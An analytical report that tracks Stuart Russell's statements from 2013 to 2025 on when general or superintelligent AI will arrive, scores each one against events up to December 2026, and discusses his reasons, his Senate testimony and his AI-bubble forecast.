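# Stuart Russell's estimates of when general AI will arrive, 2013 to 2025, and how they have held up

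## Who is Stuart Russell, and how can his timeline statements be scored?

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where his research centre is the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He has worked on artificial intelligence for more than forty years, and he and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. Much of his research is on what he calls the problem of control, which is how people can keep power over machines that will one day be more powerful than they are. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had spent the past decade on this problem, which suggests he turned to AI risk in about 2013.

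Since then he has estimated many times when machines will match or exceed human intelligence. Researchers call such an estimate a timeline. Some of Russell's statements give a number of years, while others give only a reason to expect a long or short wait. Sometimes he is reporting what colleagues or company heads expect. Treating all of these as his own forecasts would attribute predictions to him that he never made, so this report must first define its terms and scoring rules.

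### What counts as general AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any kind of task, but people differ on which tasks it must do and how well. Russell sets a high bar. His 2023 testimony defines AGI as "machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension". A footnote leaves sentience out of the definition. Russell considers a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. A chess program beats a person through competence, whether or not it feels anything. The definition includes physical work. He wrote that general-purpose AI can by definition do on its own everything that humans can do, and his examples include designing bridges, running an election, cooking dinner for a hundred guests and sorting paper from plastic. A program that argued better than every lawyer but could not control a robot to clear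 a table would not qualify.

Russell used nearly the same words in a later statement for the Senate, so the wording was deliberate. But "relevant" is somewhat imprecise. He doesn't list the relevant dimensions, so two reasonable people could disagree about whether something a given machine can't do matters.

Superintelligent AI is AI well beyond human ability. "Match or exceed" covers both human-level and superintelligent AI, which may be why Russell often swaps one term for the other. His best-known estimate, from 2019, is about superintelligent AI. The swap matters little if machines go from the human level to far above it within months. Ben Goertzel, who helped make AGI a research programme, thinks the human level is an arbitrary point on the scale anyway. But if that progress takes decades, a date for superintelligent AI is a much weaker guide to when AGI will arrive, and a person could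 consistently expect AGI soon and superintelligent AI much later.

Whether AGI has arrived depends heavily on how it is defined, and Russell and his co-author Norvig have given opposite answers. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls a 2023 essay in which Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that AGI had already arrived. Their evidence was the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and that turned out to do many things nobody had directly trained it to do. In July of the same year Russell, in *AI Regulation*, told the senators that LLMs "do not constitute AGI". The two men may have agreed on the facts, because Norvig was considering only how broad the systems' abilities were, while Russell was also considering how good they were.

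### Four questions and four verdicts

In his testimony, Russell cited several short timelines, all of them other people's. He reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years, and that an unnamed leading researcher thought AGI "possible from now onwards". Russell himself explained what he thought was missing, said it was very hard to predict when the missing pieces would arrive, and gave no date. We can fairly infer that he took Hinton's figure seriously, but we can't record it as his own estimate.

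Scoring an estimate also requires knowing which event it predicts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, from the development of a system with particular capabilities to the death of everyone. A system may exist in a laboratory for some time before it changes anything outside. For Russell's estimates, the main thing to check is whether he meant AGI, superintelligent AI, or some lesser step on the way.

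Scoring a statement also requires working out what date it implies. "In ten years" counts from the day of the statement, so a remark made in July 2023 runs to July 2033, even if people repeat it later. The wording matters too, because "by 2033", "around 2033" and "not before 2033" are different claims. If general AI arrived in 2028, that would fit the first, fit the second poorly and contradict the third.

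The last question is how confident the forecaster is. In 2023 Russell relayed that Demis Hassabis, a founder of the lab that became Google DeepMind, "would not be surprised" by something like AGI within a decade. That wording could mean a probability of 20 percent or of 70. A median is better, since it gives the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, but it doesn't show the spread. *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), gives 2040 as Ege Erdil's median for full automation. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI research will become self-reinforcing and produce extreme superintelligence within three years. Quoting only one of these numbers would misrepresent his view. Some forecasts also depend on a condition, most often that nobody deliberately slows development down.

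With those answers, we can give a claim one of four verdicts. For example, an engineer in 2015 might make some remarks about a tunnel that a crew has just begun to dig.

- Right so far: events have gone as the claim said they would, though later ones could still upset it. The engineer says that ordinary drills won't get through the granite, and in 2020 the crew gives up on them and brings in a new kind.
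- Overtaken: events have contradicted the claim, or have led the person who made it to give it up. The engineer says that no crew will manage five metres a day before 2030, and in 2024 this one does.
- Still open: the date lies ahead and nothing has settled the matter. The engineer says that the tunnel will open by 2040.
- Too vague to score: no event would clearly make the claim false. The engineer says that the tunnel will open sooner than people think.

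Russell can be right in his reasons for a forecast and badly wrong about the date, or the reverse, so his reasons need to be judged separately from his dates.

Long estimates are hard to score under any such scheme. Suppose the engineer had said that the tunnel would not open before 2075. If it opens in 2030, the claim is false. If it is still closed in 2030, the claim could still be true, but so could nearly everyone else's, including a prediction of 2035. Nobody can prove the claim right until 2075, but it can come to look unlikely much sooner. If the crew is nine tenths of the way through the mountain in 2026, the tunnel hasn't opened, but few people would bet on 2075. A long timeline for AGI is in that position in December 2026. Fast progress can make it look wrong and lead its author to drop it, but slow progress could not yet have shown it to be right.

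A central estimate is a little harder to refute than a claim that general AI won't arrive before a given year. A forecaster whose median is 2075 has put half the probability on earlier years, so an arrival in 2030 counts against the forecast only to the extent that the forecaster gave a low probability to arrival by then. If the forecaster never stated that probability, the forecast should be judged less harshly.

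### Where things stood in December 2026

There was no general agreement that any system was AGI, even on looser definitions than Russell's. The boldest claims came in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that for him personally "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. It found strong scores on many tests and no direct evaluation on others, and noted that neither man had given a definition or a threshold and that the field accepts no single test. It also warned against combining the results of different systems. The proof that OpenAI put forward in those same days for the Navier–Stokes problem in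 mathematics came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalized and checked it.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The ARC Prize Foundation also said it was not claiming AGI, although Astra had scored as high as 99.9 percent in one set-up on its test of unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Russell's standard is much stricter because it covers every relevant dimension.

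The physical half of Russell's definition makes the answer even easier. In late November 2026, Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Since that was still a forecast for the following year, making dinner for a hundred people is some way off.

Most well-placed people expect AGI soon, but they are mostly forecasting something easier than Russell's AGI. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, puts the odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, which excludes manual work and anything only exceptional people can do. Legg uses a separate term, full AGI, for the whole range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies.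 Full AGI still would not have to do physical tasks such as cooking. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

Hassabis is aiming at something like Legg's full AGI and expects it sooner. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis estimated two to three years in October, or roughly 2028 to 2029, down from three to five earlier in the year. He wants a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Few humans would pass that test, so his intellectual bar is about as high as Russell's, but "cognitive" again excludes physical tasks.

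The sharpest revisions came in November, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had given even odds of this before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for most of the gain. Kokotajlo had earlier put the chance of so large a contribution from AI by November below 4 percent, so the evidence went against his forecast two years before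 its date.

A superhuman AI researcher could be bad at everything except research, so it falls far short of what Russell describes. The same group gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That AI would come much closer because it must beat top experts at virtually every white-collar task, but white-collar work is only part of what people do.

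Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, has the most extreme threshold. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He means systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have little chance of competing against. Christiano's threshold requires a higher level of ability than Russell's definition, which requires only that a system match humans, but it is slightly narrower because "almost everything" covers less than Russell's "every". Christiano's estimate also implies that he thinks superintelligence will probably not arrive by November 2027.

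Company leaders' recent forecasts have held up better than one might guess. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. He found that superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, had been much too slow, and AI experts somewhat too slow. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and their "six months" would have been better read as six to eighteen. Todd does not apply this rule to Hassabis's two to three years, but doing so would put AGI somewhere between 2028 and 2035.

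Others expect longer timelines, some by a little and some by a lot. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. According to 张's Chinese-language report, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman allows three to four years for AI to pass the best human experts at all cognitive work on a computer. In the same conversation, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra gave a reason why the great leap might not have come even by 2036, which is that AI could excel on every benchmark and never quite cross the gap between simulation and the real world. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton doubts that there will be a single moment to forecast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the prospect of self-improving AI but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He gives no date for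 AGI there.

Erdil's forecast of 2040 is the most distant of the dated forecasts. Its threshold is probably also the closest to Russell's, since full automation, taken literally, includes work in kitchens and recycling plants.

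## When did he expect general AI before ChatGPT?

In *Human Compatible* (2019, p. 76), Russell wrote that people often ask him when superintelligent AI will arrive and that he usually refuses to answer. He did answer a few times before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and his answers hardly changed. He thought it would probably come within his children's lifetime, and more likely late in the century than in the middle of it.

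### The aliens of 2013

In November 2013 Russell gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London, to mostly retired people who were not scientists. He named five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, superior aliens visit, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose superintelligent AI because it could help people avoid extinction, live forever and travel faster than light. Then he asked the audience to imagine that aliens had sent notice that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He expected such news to cause pandemonium, but hardly anyone was reacting to the prospect of superintelligent AI.

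He later turned the idea into a joke about email, which appears in his slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. The aliens write "we shall arrive in 30-50 years" and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, a June 2015 post by Krakovna, describes a recent lecture by Russell in Cambridge with the same title as the slides.

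Counted from 2013, thirty to fifty years would put superintelligent AI between 2043 and 2063. But the message probably shouldn't be read as Russell's own forecast, and it is too vague to score as one. The joke works with any wait long enough to ignore and short enough to affect people now alive. When Russell discussed timing directly in the same slides, he gave no number of years. He listed "It's right around the corner" as a misconception and said that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent. But he added that breakthroughs are hard to predict, and that even a "non-negligible possibility in the medium term" was reason enough to start work. The aliens' dates match what he later reported as the typical researcher's expectation, so he may have borrowed them from his colleagues.

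On one slide, Russell responded to a 2014 *Harvard Business Review* prediction that by 2025 smart machines would have a higher IQ than 90 percent of Americans. He objected that machines don't have an IQ, and expected them to develop along "several narrow corridors of ability", with general intelligence coming later. His forecast has held up only in part. Nothing yet meets his standard for general intelligence, but LLMs could do a broad range of tasks long before they could do them reliably well.

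Between the two talks, in April 2014, he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, nominally a review of the AI film *Transcendence*. They repeated his line from Dulwich that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, which is a claim about importance, not timing.

### The remark at Davos

Russell's first real estimate dates from the World Economic Forum's 2015 meeting. He appeared on a televised panel there on 22 January. The programme for *A Brave New World?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) describes the panel as on the record. *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite* (Carter, 2015), a report on the panel for the news agency AFP, quotes Russell on robots that do the laundry and cars that fetch the groceries, but not on when general AI would arrive.

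Russell gave the estimate at a different meeting, held under Chatham House rules, which forbid attributing remarks to anyone present. He recalls on page 77 of his book that he still prefaced his answer with "Strictly off the record". He then said that, barring catastrophes, superintelligent AI would probably arrive in the lifetime of his children, who were quite young and might live a long time thanks to advances in medicine. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published his remarks with pictures of Terminator robots and the headline "'Sociopathic' robots could overrun the human race within a generation".

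A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, and a young child might live for another eighty, so the headline cut Russell's timeline by more than half. It also replaced the arrival of superintelligent AI with a robot takeover. An undated Youth Time report on another Davos session gave an even shorter timeline. It says Russell predicted that robots would overtake humans in "the near future", but it doesn't quote him saying so. Neither report is good evidence of what he expected.

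The remark about his children cannot be judged yet. It is safer than it looks because it sets only a latest date, so Russell would be right even if superintelligent AI arrived in 2028.

### "When pressed"

In 2016 he again gave reasons for his view. The abstract of Russell (2016), in *Q & A*, gives no year but says that superintelligence would take major breakthroughs that nobody can predict, and that steady growth in computing power would not be enough.

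Two years later, in *Stuart J. Russell*, the writer Martin Ford asked him for a prediction. Russell said that it felt "quite futile" to give a number. Ford then asked whether he expected AGI in his own lifetime, and Russell said that "when pressed" he would sometimes answer, "I expect AGI to happen in my children's lifetime". He admitted that this was a hedge, since life extension could make his children's lifetime much longer. He did say that AGI was not thousands of years away, and probably not even hundreds, because researchers could already describe the missing breakthroughs and more clever people than ever were working on them. Like his Davos prediction, this one can't be judged yet, though it concerns AGI rather than superintelligent AI.

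To explain why he would not give a number, Russell told Ford a story he has used for years. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning. Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. Russell told Ford that Szilard had the idea about sixteen hours after Rutherford's prediction of "never".

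The story is a good argument against "never", which is how Russell used it in his 2015 slides, but it is a weaker guide to speed. The idea took sixteen hours, but the atom bombs fell on Japan twelve years later, as Danny Fortson pointed out when he interviewed Russell for the *Sunday Times* in 2019. The story is also only one case, picked because the expert was so badly wrong. Russell's book has cases that point the other way. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

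No arrival date could count against Russell's story about Szilard. A sceptic could object that he would be right whether AGI came next year, since he warned everyone about Szilard, or in 2095, since he said it would take a lifetime. But he also made claims that could turn out false. On page 78 he wrote that he was "fairly confident that we have some breathing space", because superintelligent AI needed several major breakthroughs and the chain reaction had needed one. He also gave a numerical estimate, which was later than most of his colleagues'.

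### Eighty years

On page 77, straight after the Davos anecdote, Russell put his timeline at "say, eighty years". He called it considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's, and cited recent surveys in which most active researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. Eighty years from the book's publication in 2019 is 2099.

The word "say" makes the number sound like a rough conversion of "my children's lifetime" into years, and Russell offered no calculation for it. He also didn't specify whether he meant a median or a latest date. His comparison with the surveys suggests a central estimate, since being "more conservative" than people who expect AI by mid-century means expecting it later than they do. But the surveys were about human-level AI and his number was about superintelligent AI, so part of the gap may come from comparing two different events.

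His interview with Fortson has a similar figure, though it is probably Fortson's interpretation. Fortson quotes Russell as expecting superintelligent machines "in my kid's lifetime" and adds, outside the quotation marks, "In other words, the next 70 or 80 years." That roughly agrees with the book. Russell also admitted to Fortson that he was probably wrong.

He had already seen a similarly long forecast fail. On page 6 he mentions that some experts had not expected a computer to beat the best human players at the board game Go until 2097, if ever. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016 and 2017.

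The eighty years in Russell's estimate have not yet passed, so the estimate is still open. It would count as overtaken if Russell himself gave it up, which depends on what he said after ChatGPT.

How badly would an early arrival count against it? Russell never said how he spread his probability over the years, so the following is an illustration and not his forecast. Suppose that eighty years is a median and that the chance of arrival is the same every year. The probability that superintelligent AI has still not arrived then halves every eighty years, and the probability that it has arrived after t years is

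P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/80)

Russell's eighty-year estimate implies about a 6 percent chance of general AI arriving by the end of 2026, a little over seven years after the book's publication, and about a 7 percent chance of it arriving before 2028. A forecaster with a median of thirty years, close to the mid-century answer in the surveys, would have given about 15 percent and 17 percent for the same periods. An arrival before 2028 would therefore favour that forecaster over Russell by about two and a half to one, which would be only modest evidence against his estimate.

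Assuming a constant chance makes Russell's estimate look better than it should, however. That assumption suits a technology that needs one more breakthrough, and Russell thought AI needed several. If six breakthroughs must come one after another, each after an average wait of about fourteen years, the median is again eighty years, but the chance of having all six by the end of 2026 is only about 1 in 60,000. If researchers can look for all six at once, with the median still at eighty, the chance rises to about 1 in 30,000. In either case, an arrival in the 2020s would all but refute him. Some doubt about whether all six are needed would raise the chance a great deal.

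### Nearer dates in the same year

In 2019 Russell also wrote, on page 8, that success in AI was "quite unlikely" to come "in the next few years". He was right, since a few years from 2019 can't reasonably extend past the mid-2020s, and no system had met his standard by then.

Russell put the automation of routine work much earlier than superintelligent AI. On pages 119 and 120 he called it possible, "perhaps even likely", that machines would do essentially all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people "within the next few decades". The two dates are consistent, because routine work doesn't require a machine that matches people in every relevant dimension. He therefore expected most people's jobs to be at risk long before the end of the century, which readers could miss if they remember only the eighty-year figure. That claim is still open, as is a narrower one on page 74,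 that researchers would probably solve the core problems of robots that can pick up and handle varied objects within a decade, or by about 2029. He thought a robot butler was further off, since it would need something close to human-level AI.

The shortest estimate from 2019 came from other researchers. Russell told The Daily Telegraph that he knew "serious, prominent researchers who say we only have five years". Their estimate, which pointed to 2024, proved too early. Russell himself said that at least half a dozen significant steps remained, though success could still come "overnight".

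### Is eighty years too early to act?

Russell published a book about controlling superintelligent AI in 2019 because he thought the work should start even if such AI was eighty years away. In an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he asked whether people who had detected a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The right time to start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long the preparations will take, and nobody can know the second in advance. He was replying to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The 2069 date, like the thirty to fifty years in Russell's example about aliens, is part of an illustration and not a forecast.

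In a 2020 review on Overcoming Bias, *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Russell sounded modest about timing but then made an enormous request, that the whole field switch from building machines that pursue fixed objectives to building machines that learn what people want. Hanson thought nobody knew enough about such distant systems to redesign them, since they might, for example, be many small services with no global reach. He also rejected the asteroid comparison, because astronomers know what an asteroid is and what it will do when it hits. He compared Russell's warning to an abstract warning about nuclear weapons made in 1500, "way too early to do much useful". In such cases, he argued, it is usually best to build general resources and wait until people know more.

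Russell's argument shows that a distant danger can justify work now, but not that useful work is possible now, which is what Hanson disputed. Hanson was right that the details were hard to foresee. As late as 2022, Russell expected the field to turn away from relying purely on large trained networks, but LLMs now lead it.

But Hanson's advice to wait depends on getting enough notice, and he assumed that people would know a lot more a decade before general AI arrived. If Hassabis is right about 2028 or 2029, that decade had already begun when Hanson published his review. Hanson took the eighty years from Russell's own book, and a shorter estimate would have made his case much weaker.

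### The last statements before ChatGPT

In February 2020 Russell told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, "I think this decade will be the decade where we figure out language." He added that the result wouldn't be perfect. He was thinking of assistants that could hold a real conversation and read a person's emails for content. His prediction has been right so far, and the progress he expected took much less than the decade.

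His clearest statement about general AI came a few months later, during the first pandemic lockdowns, in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. Russell said that he expected human-level AI, of a seriously risky kind, "more towards the end of the century rather than mid-century". Most AI researchers expected it around mid-century. This time he was talking about the same event as the surveys, so his estimate really was later than his colleagues'. It was also easier to prove wrong than his remark about his children's lifetime, since an arrival in 2035 would count against it. The estimate is still open, but of all his statements before ChatGPT, it is the one that fast progress is most likely to prove wrong.

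In September 2021, Kurt Andersen, the host of Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, suggested to Russell that general AI might come suddenly or "might take till the end of the century", and asked whether that was right. Russell neither accepted nor rejected the date. "We can't say exactly how it's going to happen," he said. Instead, he estimated that the field had made perhaps a dozen or twenty breakthroughs so far and might need another five or ten.

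Those counts imply a date, though Russell did not work it out. AI began as a field in 1956, so twelve to twenty breakthroughs in 65 years is one every three to five and a half years. At that pace, another five to ten would take 16 to 54 years, finishing between about 2037 and 2075. This is only a rough illustration, and the remaining breakthroughs may be harder than the earlier ones. But Russell had told Ford that they would probably come quite quickly, given the money and talent entering the field. His numbers therefore fit the typical researcher's mid-century date better than they fit eighty years.

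He was no more specific in 2022. Early that year, he said of general-purpose AI on a World Economic Forum podcast, "Right now, we're not very close to it", which is too vague to score. That spring, about half a year before ChatGPT came out, Russell (2022) wrote in *If We Succeed* that the vast majority of AI researchers now expected human-level AI this century. He also quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who had said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years", and added that this "remains true today". Counted from 2022, that range runs from 2027 to 2522. The forecast is still open, but such a wide range gives almost no indication of when to expect AGI.

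## How far did he shorten his estimate after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and why?

Russell almost certainly came to expect AGI sooner after ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Nobody can say by how many years, because he gave no new estimate to compare with his 2019 estimate of eighty years, either to the Senate in 2023 or to the press in December 2025. He came closest in January 2026, when he gave a probability but no date.

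### What he told the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee. His written testimony gave only other people's dates for AGI. Hinton's estimate of 5 to 20 years runs from 2028 to 2043 and Hassabis's estimate of a decade runs to July 2033, so neither can be judged yet. An unnamed researcher's "possible from now onwards" is too vague to score. Russell also quoted Hassabis's prediction that in maybe a couple of years the chatbots of 2023 would look trivial beside what was coming. Hassabis was right about this, since those chatbots got long additions wrong and three years later Astra was formalizing and checking a proof about Navier–Stokes.

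The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains no date from Russell either, though two exchanges could be mistaken for estimates. In the first, Senator Amy Klobuchar remarked that "We don't really have 3 years to spare on AI", and Russell agreed. They were discussing how long regulators could wait, as he had just described spending three years negotiating for research data with a social media platform that then backed out. Later the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio answered that it could be a few years or a couple of decades. Russell spoke next, about funding safety research, and did not give a date. His silence is weak evidence that he agreed with Blumenthal, especially as he had told the same senators in writing that the timing was very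 hard to predict.

Russell reported that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than previously estimated, but he didn't say whether he felt the same. Bengio explicitly revised his own estimate in his opening statement. He said that systems like ChatGPT had led many top researchers, "including myself", to revise their estimates for human-level intelligence. They had thought it was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could come within a few years or decades, which is still a very wide range.

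He sent the Senate a second statement that December, for a forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), he said that progress was accelerating and that some people thought AGI was already here in rudimentary form. He repeated Hassabis's estimate of a decade and his colleagues' change of mind, but left out Hinton's figure and his own July remark that scaling was unlikely to be enough. He probably left out the remark to save space, since the statement is far shorter and refers back to the July testimony, and he has kept making the same point since, though he may have grown less sure of it at the time. He also wrote that fully automated online companies, in trading or lending for example, were "expected soon", which is too vague to score.

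### His reasons

Russell had several reasons to think AGI was nearer, some better than others, and the most concrete was money. He cited Ian Hogarth, a venture capitalist who later chaired a British government AI taskforce. Hogarth reported that the computing budgets of the largest machine-learning projects had grown 100-million-fold since 2012, doubling about every five months. He also counted eight organisations that had raised a total of $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 to develop AGI. Russell compared that with the US National Science Foundation, which had about a tenth as much to spend on all of science over the same period. By the time of the hearing, Russell put the investment at roughly $10 billion a month.

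Russell doesn't think that more computing power leads to AGI, so Hogarth's first figure is weaker evidence for him than for someone who does. For him, the money mattered because it paid for people to look for new ideas. He valued AGI at $14 quadrillion and compared it to a magnet that pulls harder as the field gets closer. But the money helps in this way only if it funds a variety of ideas, and he later complained that it didn't. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast from February 2026, he was most surprised that nearly everyone was pursuing the same strategy. On his view, then, much of the money was doing less to bring AGI closer than the totals suggest.

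Russell's own forecast in the testimony was that the field was unlikely to give up on LLMs as a route to AGI in the near future, with investors putting in billions every month. That has been right so far. He had changed his mind since 2022, when he expected the field to turn elsewhere.

A second reason was how many of his colleagues had changed their minds. This is anecdotal evidence from the people Russell happened to talk to, but a large survey supports it. In late 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several co-authors asked 2,778 published AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. In a similar survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, the date was 2060, so the field's estimate moved thirteen years closer in a little over one year. When asked about automating every occupation, the same researchers gave a much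 later date, 2116, though this was also down from 2164 in the earlier survey. The gap between their answers to two similar questions suggests that few of them had a firm date in mind.

Nothing Russell said supports taking exactly thirteen years off his eighty-year estimate. The number of colleagues who changed their minds is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because they were mostly reacting to the same few chatbots that he had seen himself.

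The last reason was that nobody knew what LLMs were. A team at Microsoft had spent months with GPT-4 and reported "sparks" of AGI, while other researchers dismissed LLMs as "stochastic parrots". Russell placed them somewhere between an intelligent person and a page torn from a book, which displays clever words without being clever. He thought people's intuitions about LLMs were unreliable because nobody had met anything that had read thousands of times more than any human. This kind of uncertainty makes both a very early and a late arrival harder to rule out, so it is a reason to widen an estimate but not necessarily to bring it forward.

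None of this amounts to a date, and Russell didn't think his case for regulation needed one. He told the Senate twice that it is far better to prepare now and find there is plenty of time than to prepare too late. In late 2025, when critics were mocking people worried about AI for having expected AGI any minute, he replied in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case "isn't about imminence".

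### The "2030" of December 2025

The 2030 date used to promote Russell's appearance on Steven Bartlett's podcast on 4 December 2025 doesn't belong among his own estimates. The full title of the episode, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), includes a warning that 2030 might be the point of no return, and its blurb offers an explanation of how AGI could replace humans by then. The programme wrote both as advertising, and neither quotes Russell. Company heads were giving similar dates at the time, and even if Russell repeated one, that wouldn't mean he agreed with it. The programme's claim is also too vague to score, because "might" and "could" leave room for any outcome.

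The 2030 date fits poorly with what Russell told The Times in his other interview that month. He doubted that LLM chatbots would lead to AGI and said they might have reached "pretty much the plateau". But Whitworth (2025), who interviewed him for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, also asked how worried he was about AI that could threaten humanity's existence. Four years earlier Russell had said that it wasn't a "visceral fear", but this time he said, "It feels quite a lot closer."

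That is the clearest statement that his own view had moved, but it is too vague to score. It also compares 2025 with 2021, so it doesn't show which way he moved after 2023. He may have shortened his estimate a lot when GPT-4 came out and then lengthened it a little, as many others did. Most of the people Obsolete's author interviewed said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the previous year.

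### The bubble

Russell also told Whitworth that the AI bubble had a 75 percent chance of bursting, and he explained the figure to the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) the following month. He thought reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering, had brought the field closer to AGI but probably weren't enough without new ideas. His gut feeling was that the necessary breakthroughs had a 25 percent chance of coming in time. If they didn't, the bubble would burst because companies couldn't earn enough from existing technology to justify their investments.

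In the February podcast he put that investment at about $3 trillion for 2026 to 2028 and still thought AGI was several major breakthroughs away. He expects a collapse to happen quickly once it starts. In The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry*, he warns that if momentum slows, investors and companies could all "run for the exits". He points to the AI winter of the 1980s, when the systems weren't making money.

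The bubble had not burst by December 2026. The forecast could still come true, but the year's events made it look less likely. In September, Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In October, Todd scored forecasts and found that Anthropic and OpenAI together had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

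Russell's two probabilities add up to 100 percent, so they omit a third outcome, in which AI companies earn enough to satisfy their investors without reaching AGI. So far 2026 has looked more like that outcome than either of his. Still, $100 billion a year is small next to $3 trillion. Even if the two companies' revenue doubled every year, their total would not reach $3 trillion until the fifth year, before costs. His worry about the money was reasonable, though he was probably too sure that only AGI could bring in enough.

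He based part of the forecast on doubts about AI's benefits in software, the field where people expected to see them first. He told Whitworth that the evidence was "pretty mixed, even for routine software production". He told Handelsblatt that some experiments had found gains of 20 or 30 percent, but that many came from companies with an interest in the result. Some independent studies had found that programmers felt more productive but weren't, because they had to understand and repair the AI's code.

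That was a fair account of the research at the time, but it is now out of date for the leading laboratories. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress would be hard to explain if the company's programmers were fooling themselves about the speedup. The claim is still unsettled for routine software in ordinary companies, because writing code faster doesn't guarantee more finished software that people want.

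### What a 25 percent chance does to eighty years

The Handelsblatt figure is the best evidence of how far Russell had moved. He said that if the breakthroughs came in time, the result would be AGI systems with more power than humans, so the 25 percent refers to roughly the same event as the eighty years. He didn't say when the bubble would burst, which means that the figure can't be turned into a date. It can be compared with the old estimate, though. With a median of eighty years and an equal chance every year, as before, the time needed to build up a 25 percent chance is

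t = 80 × log₂(1 / 0.75) ≈ 33 years

For the two statements to agree, the bubble would have to last until about 2059 if the chance is constant each year, or about 2079 if six breakthroughs must come one after another. Investment bubbles don't last that long. Five years would be a generous guess for this one, and the constant-chance version of the old estimate gives only about a 4 percent chance over that period.

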